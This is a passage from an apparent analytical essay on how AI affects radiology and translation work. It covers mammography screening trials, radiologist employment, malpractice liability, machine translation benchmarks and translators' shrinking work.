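Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since proposed a similar division of labour for hospitals. In one version, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, the AI reads some scans, radiologists read others and both read the rest.

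### The Swedish trial: one reader instead of two

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women screened have no cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard system or to one in which an AI helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

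The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Interim results showed a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload.

Screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. With or without the AI, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after an exam that seemed clear, were 12% less common with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it.

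That 12% fall was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's main test was only whether the AI system was less than 20% worse, and the system passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release from the journal, presents the fall as an established effect.

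The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Some of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but detecting either kind raises the share of cancers caught.

This result is consistent with Agarwal's experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. Agarwal's team compared the same doctor's readings with and without an AI's estimate. The Swedish trial compared readings by two doctors with a system that used AI to assign a second doctor where one was most likely to be useful. But the Swedish radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the sorting from that of the marks.

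The study shows that most mammograms don't need a second human reader when an AI sorts them. A radiologist read every exam in both groups, so the study didn't test whether the first reader is needed.

### The German study: a warning after the doctor's decision

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half of the exams as normal. It classed about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but displayed a warning with the suspicious area marked only if the radiologist had finished reading the exam and found nothing wrong. For the remaining exams, the software showed nothing.

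After statistical adjustment, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The design avoids much of the trouble in Agarwal's experiment because doctors form their own opinion before any warning appears and never see uncertain estimates like those that misled Agarwal's radiologists.

The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, and some used it for exams tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest. This put more of the cancers into the comparison group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with the AI software and 6.0 without it, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the correction. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts,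 which in some women would never become dangerous.

The study also recorded what happened when doctors and the AI disagreed. The figures below are for women in the AI group.

| Exams | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 11,603 | 1,679 | 7 |
| AI warned of cancer and the doctor changed their mind | 541 | 204 | 3 |
| AI tagged the exam normal but doctors recalled the woman | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |

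Radiologists found many cancers when they accepted the AI's warnings. They also found some when they overruled its "normal" tags, but with many more false alarms than screening usually involves. Whether finding one cancer justifies 95 recalls depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy woman, and accuracy figures don't measure that.

Doctors also rejected about half of the warnings they saw. Some rejections spared healthy women a recall, but others may have left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues need several years of follow-up to tell which were which.

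### Leaving scans unread

If doctors add so little when an AI is confident an exam is normal, a screening programme could stop having them read those exams. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this with their data. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, rather than the 17.6% they observed, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Doctors would have done 56.7% fewer readings.

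The simulation may make doctors look less useful than they are, because the tag could have made them less careful, an effect called automation bias. They spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal and 30 seconds on exams with neither a tag nor a warning. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged exams, while doctors using the ordinary software found 2.3 per 10,000 among exams that the AI also rated normal. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the doctors had chosen which exams to read with which software. Both groups recalled about 1% of the women whose exams the AI rated normal, which is evidence against automation bias, though the bias could still explain part of the gap in detection rates.

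A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot compared two ways of assessing mammography exams, applying both to each of 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the second, exams that the AI classified as low-risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The second method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, which works out to about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

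Every woman in the trial went through both systems. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI system alone found 54 cancers and the standard system alone found 24. The AI had marked 11 of those 24 as low-risk, so no doctor in that system looked at them. Nine of the 11 were in exams that used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. A hospital could therefore keep doctors reading the kinds of exam on which its AI is weaker.

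### Which readings still need a doctor

The case for a doctor is strongest when the AI is unsure, because unaided radiologists did better than the AI on those X-rays in Agarwal's experiment. In every breast screening system tested so far, including the Spanish one, doctors also read the suspicious exams, so none of these trials shows how well an AI would do if it made the final decision about whom to recall.

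Accuracy gives little reason to have a second doctor read low-risk mammograms, and the Spanish trial casts doubt on having even one doctor read them. A doctor who reads them still catches a few cancers, but might catch more by spending the same hours on uncertain exams. Accuracy also doesn't justify showing doctors every AI estimate and hoping they combine it well with their own judgment.

The share of cases that need a doctor will probably shrink as AI improves. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy still gave people many cases but was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Radiologists may keep their advantage for longer, because they know far more about their task than members of the public know about random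 statements.

Part of that advantage comes from the patient's history, which CheXpert never saw. Privacy rules and the work of removing names from medical records make such histories hard to use for training. A hospital that solved these problems could give the machine the same history it gives the doctor.

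## Radiology: why employment grew

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet.

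Hinton has since revised the forecast. In an email quoted in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects that within a few years, a radiologist and an AI will interpret most medical images together.

The narrower claim fits the accuracy studies fairly well. But the original advice was about careers, and a medical student who took it in 2016 would have passed up one of the best-paid specialties in American medicine.

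### Ten years of growth

The American College of Radiology reports that the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, or about 1.8% a year. The economist Christoph Herpfer gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a lower figure, about 10% over the past decade. Lohr reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, but a famous hospital can grow by hiring from other hospitals.

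Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives a figure of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over those years, so most of the increase was inflation. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 openings, about a fifth of which had been listed for more than 60 days. Some of those openings exist because people are leaving. The share of radiologists who quit each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

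The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* projects that the number of radiologists, which was 37,482 in 2023, will grow by 26% to 40% by 2055. The supply projection extrapolates from training places and departures, so it isn't evidence of how AI will affect employment.

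Britain's radiology workforce has grown faster, from a smaller base. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* counts the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants (senior specialists) in the National Health Service, up 4.3% in a year and 3.9% a year since 2020. Eleven doctors now apply for each training place, compared with four in 2013. The College estimates that the country needs another 2,313 radiologists, a shortfall of 32%. The College represents the profession and sets the standard behind that estimate, but hospitals' spending supports the estimate. In 2025 they paid £362 million for overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to read scans their own doctors couldn't read during normal hours.

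Even so, 38% of British radiology departments had a hiring freeze in 2025, twice as many as the year before. Hospitals can be short of radiologists and still not hire them, so a shortage protects employment less than it seems to.

### How much of the day goes on reading

The most common explanation for the growth is that radiologists do much more than read scans. People who argue this often say that reading takes only 36% of radiologists' time. That figure comes from *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), a study in which an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area in late 2012. The observer recorded about 154 hours of day shifts (Yee, 2013, *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*). Planning how to perform scans took 12.7% of the time, personal matters took 7.1%, and the remaining 43.8% went on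 work such as supervising scans, teaching, meetings and advising other doctors.

Other estimates are higher. British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, according to the Royal College. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) estimates that radiologists spend 66.7% of their time performing and interpreting imaging studies, a category that includes hands-on procedures. Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, averaged the Vancouver results with a study of a single trainee in brain imaging. He also tried 80%, because both studies were weighted towards teaching hospitals. The share may be higher still for radiologists who read scans from home for a remote company.

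Most radiologists spend very little time with patients. Langlotz's average is 0.2% of the day, or about one minute in eight hours. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. Reincke performs procedures on patients, so her point applies better to her own work than to that of colleagues who mostly read images.

If a machine read all the scans and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 36% to 67% fewer radiologist hours for the same number of scans. The rest of the job would keep some radiologists employed, but it can't explain why there are more of them than in 2016.

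Herpfer argues that doctors would spend the time they saved on their other tasks. Those tasks can expand. British consultants spend 6.4 hours a week in meetings where specialists discuss patients, up from about four in 2015. But that extra time did not come from machines, and the College counts some of the meeting hours as a burden. Herpfer's argument will remain untested until AI takes over a large share of the reading.

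### More scans

Demand has grown faster than the workforce. In England, the number of complex scans (mostly CT and MRI) rose by 9% in the latest year, about twice as fast as the number of consultants. In the US, radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Ageing is part of the reason, because older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population. But English emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while visits per head stayed level, and the population didn't age nearly fast enough to explain the increase. Eric Christensen, who studies the radiology workforce at the Neiman Institute, told the City University of New York publication Issue Number One that emergency doctors with no time for a full examination can use a scan as a shortcut. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves against lawsuits.

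Faster reading can raise demand for scans. Mousa describes the effects of hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and the hospital laid off no radiologists. Across the US, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also improved during those years, so digital reading doesn't explain all of the growth, but this is good evidence that doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

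It is much less clear that AI has had this effect. AI built into scanners does produce images faster, and more of the British departments that use it say it has added to their workload than say it has reduced it, probably because there are more scans to read. But so far AI mostly hasn't made reading scans cheaper, so it can't have increased demand much that way.

### Tools that save little time

In the Royal College's census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters had noticed no effect. Langlotz explains in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that programs flagging abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which flags are false. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls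 himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that he makes more decisions every day because of AI.

Most tools also detect only one kind of finding. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. A radiologist would need dozens of programs to cover an ordinary day, and a hospital would have to test each one on its own patients, because accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new site. About 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

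Hospitals have adopted a reading tool quickly before, so caution alone probably doesn't explain the slow adoption of AI. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying $7 extra per screening mammogram for using it in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. They did so even though a large study had found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Adoption seems to depend heavily on who pays, so it could speed up again if an AI tool clearly saved money.

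The most likely candidate is software that drafts the report for the doctor to correct. In the census, 11% of British departments used it, and 24% of those said it had cut their workload, the highest share for any kind of AI.

### Who has to sign

American rules are written for a system in which a doctor reads every scan. The public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Federal rules also require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

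The FDA requires more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. Makers of an assistive tool need only show that it matches products already on sale. An autonomous tool must also detect images it can't handle and give no reading for them. IDx-DR, one of the few to pass, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it refers patients to a specialist if the photographs are too poor.

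Malpractice insurers are another obstacle. Mousa quotes standard contract language that limits coverage to readings a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. But the maker of IDx-DR agrees to compensate clinics for the system's errors if they follow the instructions, so a doctor doesn't have to be the one who pays for a mistake.

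These rules keep a doctor involved in every scan, but they don't determine how long the doctor spends on it. If a radiologist could safely approve an AI's draft in ten seconds, a hospital could follow the rules with far fewer radiologists. American payment rules also can't explain why Britain's radiology workforce grew about twice as fast as America's.

### How jurors judge an ignored warning

When a patient sues, the AI's output can become evidence against the doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Michael Bernstein's team varied what participants learned about the AI.

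| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who missed something the AI had caught therefore looked worse than one who had worked without AI. The effect of using AI on the overall risk of losing in court depends on how often this happens. With these percentages, jurors would be harsher on average toward radiologists who used AI if it had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds they missed. (At a quarter, the average is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 50%, or 56%.) A good AI would probably flag more than that, but radiologists using it should also miss fewer bleeds, which would give patients fewer reasons to sue.

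In a second experiment, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged but the radiologist had missed. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions of the story, but 75% blamed the radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, so the legally safer workflow uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

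These participants decided from short written accounts, without lawyers or expert witnesses to challenge them. But the pattern may extend beyond juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was, from 1 to 7. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, American adults gave doctors 5.45 for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians, whose opinions carry great weight in German courts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

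Radiologists have an incentive to agree when the AI flags an abnormality. If they overrule a false alarm, they spare the patient a needless test but nobody thanks them, whereas overruling a correct warning may put them before a jury that knows the AI flagged what they missed. Legal liability therefore helps keep radiologists employed, since somebody has to answer for the reading, but it also discourages the independent judgment that makes them worth employing.

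### The hospital chief who wants fewer radiologists

The strongest public challenge has come from Mitchell Katz, who employs many radiologists as head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. On 25 March 2026 he told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he wanted AI to read screening exams first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. The head of a struggling Brooklyn hospital said this would be a "game-changer".

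David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital group, said that when his system's AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about three times in 10,000. Most women screened have no cancer, so even a program that cleared everybody would rarely be wrong. In Germany's PRAIM study, screening found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so such a program would be wrong roughly 60 times in 10,000 in a similar group. Lubarsky later said that people had misrepresented his position and that he was talking only about low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* by Rad AI, which sells report-drafting software to radiologists.

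Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". That is too strong as a claim about every kind of scan. In the Spanish mammography trial, no radiologist read the low-risk exams, and although the AI-based system missed a few cancers in that group, it found more overall. Suhail's claim is easier to defend if he means CT and MRI scans of patients who are already ill, because no similar trial of those scans supports Katz.

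Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, objected that the savings would be too small. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his estimate that radiologists account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them wouldn't close a projected deficit of $1.2 billion. It wouldn't, but up to $92 million a year is still a lot of money, and the department doesn't need a single measure to close the whole deficit. Brunner also expects lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist any change in the rules, which is a good reason to doubt that the rules will change soon.

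Europe already permits a limited version of what Katz wants. Since 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit has held European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Certification allows the company to sell the system, but doesn't oblige any health service to use or pay for it.

### If nobody had to sign

Radiologist employment in the United States grew while the signature rule was in force, but AI wasn't saving much reading time in those years, so the rule had few job losses to prevent. Employment figures from that period therefore can't show how many jobs depend on the rule.

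In the most detailed forecast so far, Langlotz listed radiologists' tasks and estimated how much time each kind of AI would save within five years, using his own judgment where he found no published evidence. He projects that a given amount of imaging will take 33% fewer hours, with a range of 14% to 49%. Much of the saving comes from having AI draft reports, which would need no rule change because a doctor would still sign them. The other large part comes from letting AI handle normal exams alone, which he assumes would cover half of mammograms and 40% of plain X-rays but only 3% of other scans. Abolishing the signature rule would therefore affect mammography and X-ray work first.

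He concludes that job losses are unlikely because growth in imaging will probably more than offset the time saved per scan. To offset a 33% fall in hours per scan, volume would have to rise 49% in five years. The table combines his three estimates with different rates of growth. The lowest rate comes from a forecast in Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage* that imaging will grow by at most 26.9% by 2055 if people of each age keep having as many scans as they do now.

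| Growth in scans over five years | If AI saves 14% | If AI saves 33% | If AI saves 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (a larger and older population only) | −11% | −30% | −47% |
| 33% (England's recent rate for complex scans) | +15% | −11% | −32% |
| 41% (doubling every ten years) | +22% | −5% | −28% |

*Change in total radiologist hours needed after five years.*

Langlotz reports that CT and MRI-type scans nearly doubled in the past decade, but growth at that rate would still fall slightly short of offsetting his central estimate of the hours saved. Population growth and ageing would offset very little. His conclusion is still reasonable for the next few years, since he expects many hospitals to adopt these tools slowly or not at all, and the current shortage of radiologists could absorb a modest fall in hours. But it depends on doctors ordering more scans per patient every year. The Royal College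 complains that many scans do patients no good, and a health service that stopped ordering those scans would need fewer radiologists.

A fall in hours would probably affect trainees before established doctors. About 21% of British consultants are likely to retire within five years, so hospitals could cut a tenth of their posts just by not replacing everyone who left. Trainees would also get less practice if an AI reported the normal X-rays, which are among the simpler scans they learn on. More than half of British department heads already worry that sending scans to outside companies limits training.

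## Translation: which work shrank and which remained

Most translated text now reaches its reader without a translator seeing it, while doctors still read almost every scan, so translation is much closer than radiology to what Hinton predicted in 2016. Official job counts look better than this suggests, partly because they combine translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech. Translating ordinary documents from scratch seems to have shrunk the most.

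### How good the machines are

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests translation systems on texts they haven't seen. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how bilingual judges rated the systems in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the judges marked each error as minor or major, then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators also sorted the errors by type, and a formula turned them into a penalty.

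In 15 pairs the judges also scored a professional's translation, which finished in the top group only six times.

| Translation | Professional | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
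| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

*Average score out of 100 for a selection of pairs. Only scores in the same row are comparable.*

Machines tend to do worse in languages with little text to learn from, but the results only partly fit this pattern. The professional beat the machines in Japanese, which has plenty of text. In Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal that few systems handle well, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the professional by 94.9 to 92.6. In Maasai, neither the professional nor any machine averaged as high as 10, and the systems often wrote Swahili instead.

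Tom Kocmi, who helps run the contest, said on SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie* that the professionals get tired, work under time pressure and aren't allowed to start from machine output. Their work also doesn't get the correction that a published book or a sworn translation would. But plenty of commercial translation is done in a hurry too, so their work is a fair standard for much of the market.

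Machines seem to have reached that standard around 2024. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined earlier WMT results and found that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The languages changed from year to year, so the trend is less clear than these counts suggest. Judges found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair.

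The judges' scores are also not very reliable. When several judges scored the same 2025 texts, their scores had a correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A researcher who rechecked 40 of the Serbian documents found that the official judges had left some non-existent words unmarked. Gemini still clearly beat the professional on the recheck, though the professional produced slightly more passages that the researcher found exceptionally natural.

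The best systems match or beat a professional who works alone, from scratch and to a deadline, on general texts in several major languages. It is still disputed whether they beat a careful professional with time and an editor. Specialised vocabulary is also a weak point. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that, in a contest on English–Turkish scientific texts, models fell well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

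Literary texts scored highest in 2025 and speech scored lowest, partly because the automatic speech transcripts were faulty. The literary result is less impressive than it sounds, because the English source was a single amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and judges who count errors may give top marks to a correct but lifeless translation.

People also don't always use the best system. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI company Cohere's comparison of its own new translation model with Google Translate. On a 2024 test set, Google Translate scored 80.8 and Cohere's model 80.6, but on the harder 2026 texts, Google Translate scored 68.2 and Cohere's model 83.6. The two tests used different automatic scoring methods, so only part of the change may be due to the texts.

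Automatic scores can mislead, especially when developers train a system to do well on them. One 2025 entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on automatic scores in every language pair but one, but human judges ranked it considerably lower. Most automatic scoring compares a translation with a human one. Kim and colleagues tested eight scoring methods using human translations that contained mistakes, and none reliably detected when the human version named the wrong person or place.

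### What Google Translate did to translators' jobs

In the best-known study of translators' employment, the Oxford economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Translator employment was weaker in areas where people adopted Google Translate more.

A simple comparison of this kind could mislead. A city with many recent immigrants may use Google Translate heavily and also employ many interpreters, which would hide any harm to interpreters' employment. In another city, a translation agency may close for unrelated reasons and its clients may then switch to Google Translate, so the job losses would cause the increased use.

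Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much an area uses Google Translate but has no other connection with its translators' jobs. If areas where this factor increases use of the app also have fewer translators, the app is probably responsible. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the effect where it shouldn't exist. Both checks supported the main result. The weakness of any instrumental variable is the assumption that it has no other connection with the outcome, which data alone can't prove.

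In an essay for the German foundation Convoco, Frey estimates that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. According to lecture notes in the app Coconote about the study, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less for each 1% increase in the use of machine translation.

The 28,000 jobs are growth that didn't happen. The number of interpreters and translators in the United States still rose, from about 58,000 in 2010 to about 78,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding 28,000 to the later figure would give 106,000, or growth of more than 80% in 13 years. The Bureau had forecast 42% growth for the decade to 2020, one of its faster forecasts, so 28,000 may be too high, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

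The study might also miss some of the damage because translators can work from anywhere. A company in Chicago that switches to Google Translate may be dropping a freelancer in Texas or Argentina. A comparison between American cities would then record the app's use in Chicago and the lost work somewhere else, or not at all. It would also miss any fall in demand that hit every city equally.

The study also covered wages, but the summary of the economists' own column, VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), reports a decline only in employment. Average wages are a poor guide to what the remaining translators earn, because if the worst-paid leave first, the average can rise while everyone who stays earns less.

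Machine translation also reduced demand for language skills in other jobs. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that areas that used it more had fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering. A bilingual salesperson still has a job selling, but the second language is worth less, much as London cab drivers' knowledge of the streets lost value.

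These findings are only limited evidence about the effects of ChatGPT and later models, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and overlaps with only the last year or so of the study. People who translate with a chatbot also aren't counted as Google Translate users. Chatbots can follow a style guide or rewrite a clumsy sentence on request, which the 2010 app couldn't, so their effect could be larger than the study's estimate, or of a different kind.

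### Vacancies, freelancers and surveys

Job vacancies once supported a more hopeful view. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper, mapped online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* describes that demand as stable. In the EU countries covered, the share of these advertisements in which employers asked for AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6%, which suggested that translators would work alongside machines. The OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) also treated this as possible.

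The optimistic interpretation was reasonable for salaried jobs in 2019. But many translators are freelancers, and job vacancies don't fall when an agency sends a freelancer half as many documents. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release.

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal (2024) studied translation jobs on a freelance platform in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a paper listed by the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2024). They treated Google's 2016–17 switch to neural networks, which greatly improved its translations, as a natural experiment. Human translators completed fewer jobs after the switch, and the fall was larger for analytical texts than for texts with cultural or emotional content. The arrival of ChatGPT had similar effects.

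This evidence is more direct than the comparison of cities because it tracks individual transactions before and after machine translation suddenly improved. But clients on such platforms tend to want cheap, quick work, so they are probably more willing to switch to machines than a law firm or a publisher would be.

Translators report losses from generative AI. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to it, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. The true shares may be lower, because people who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey. Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75% of translators expected generative AI to reduce their income, but fear of future losses is weak evidence.

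Marc Eybert-Guillon became a translator in 2017 and later founded a company that adapts video games for foreign markets. In Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, he says translators' position reminds him of a well-known meme about a condemned man on the gallows. Other office workers now worry about competition from machines, which translators have faced for years.

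### Correcting the machine

Much of the remaining commercial work is post-editing, in which a program translates the text and a person corrects it. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch and introduced post-editing instead. Translators lost the part of the job that many of them liked. The newspaper contrasts translation with software development, where AI writes more of the code and people spend more time on coordination and taste.

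The editor usually works through the text sentence by sentence, with the original next to the machine's version. A light edit removes only what would mislead or confuse a reader, while a full edit is supposed to produce something as good as a translation done from scratch.

Agencies normally pay less per word for post-editing because it is faster. If the rate falls to 60% of the old one, a translator has to work 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Someone who works only 1.4 times as fast earns 0.6 × 1.4 = 84% of the old hourly income. How much faster a translator can work depends heavily on the quality of the machine's version, which the translator doesn't control.

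Post-editing also lets the machine make choices that a translator starting from a blank page would make, such as where to break a long sentence, how formal to be and what to do with a pun. At post-editing rates, it rarely pays to rework a sentence that is merely dull, so the finished text tends to stay close to the machine's version, and often to the structure of the original.

Measured by correctness, though, the combination may work very well. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an AI model to score the entries in the 2026 contest. Human translations made by post-editing came first or second in all six language pairs where they appeared, while those written from scratch ranked 13.3 on average. In the two pairs that included both kinds, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the post-edited version came first and the one from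 scratch came 15th.

The scorer was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. If human judges agree with its scores, translation is a field where a person with a machine still beats either alone, unlike chess. But Kim and colleagues point out that the model may simply give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source, and so mark down the freer work of a good human translator. The contest's organisers evidently see value in post-editing, since WMT (2026) encouraged its human translators to do it and planned no human version for many language pairs.

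Post-editing could meet the override condition more easily than reviewing X-rays because a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. An editor who needlessly changes a correct translation mostly replaces it with another correct one, which wastes time but does little harm. A doctor who overrules a correct "no cancer" reading, by contrast, has made a mistake.

The greater danger is that the editor will miss errors. Modern systems write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong, so "the drug improved symptoms" reads as smoothly as the correct "the drug did not improve symptoms." The editor can catch such an error only by reading the original carefully, and an editor paid by the word earns less per hour by doing so. The client often can't check the translation either, because nobody in the office reads the language.

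Companies have started to automate post-editing as well. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) describes a test at the language company Welocalize of a system that corrects machine translations using the client's style guide. The system processed 71,262 passages of real work, and 60 professional translators assessed a sample of 6,618. The translators were still judging quality, but a company needs far fewer people to inspect a sample than to correct every sentence. Booking.com also uses AI to check AI translations, according to *The machine translation newsletter* (Machine Translate, 2026).

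### Courts, clinics and summits

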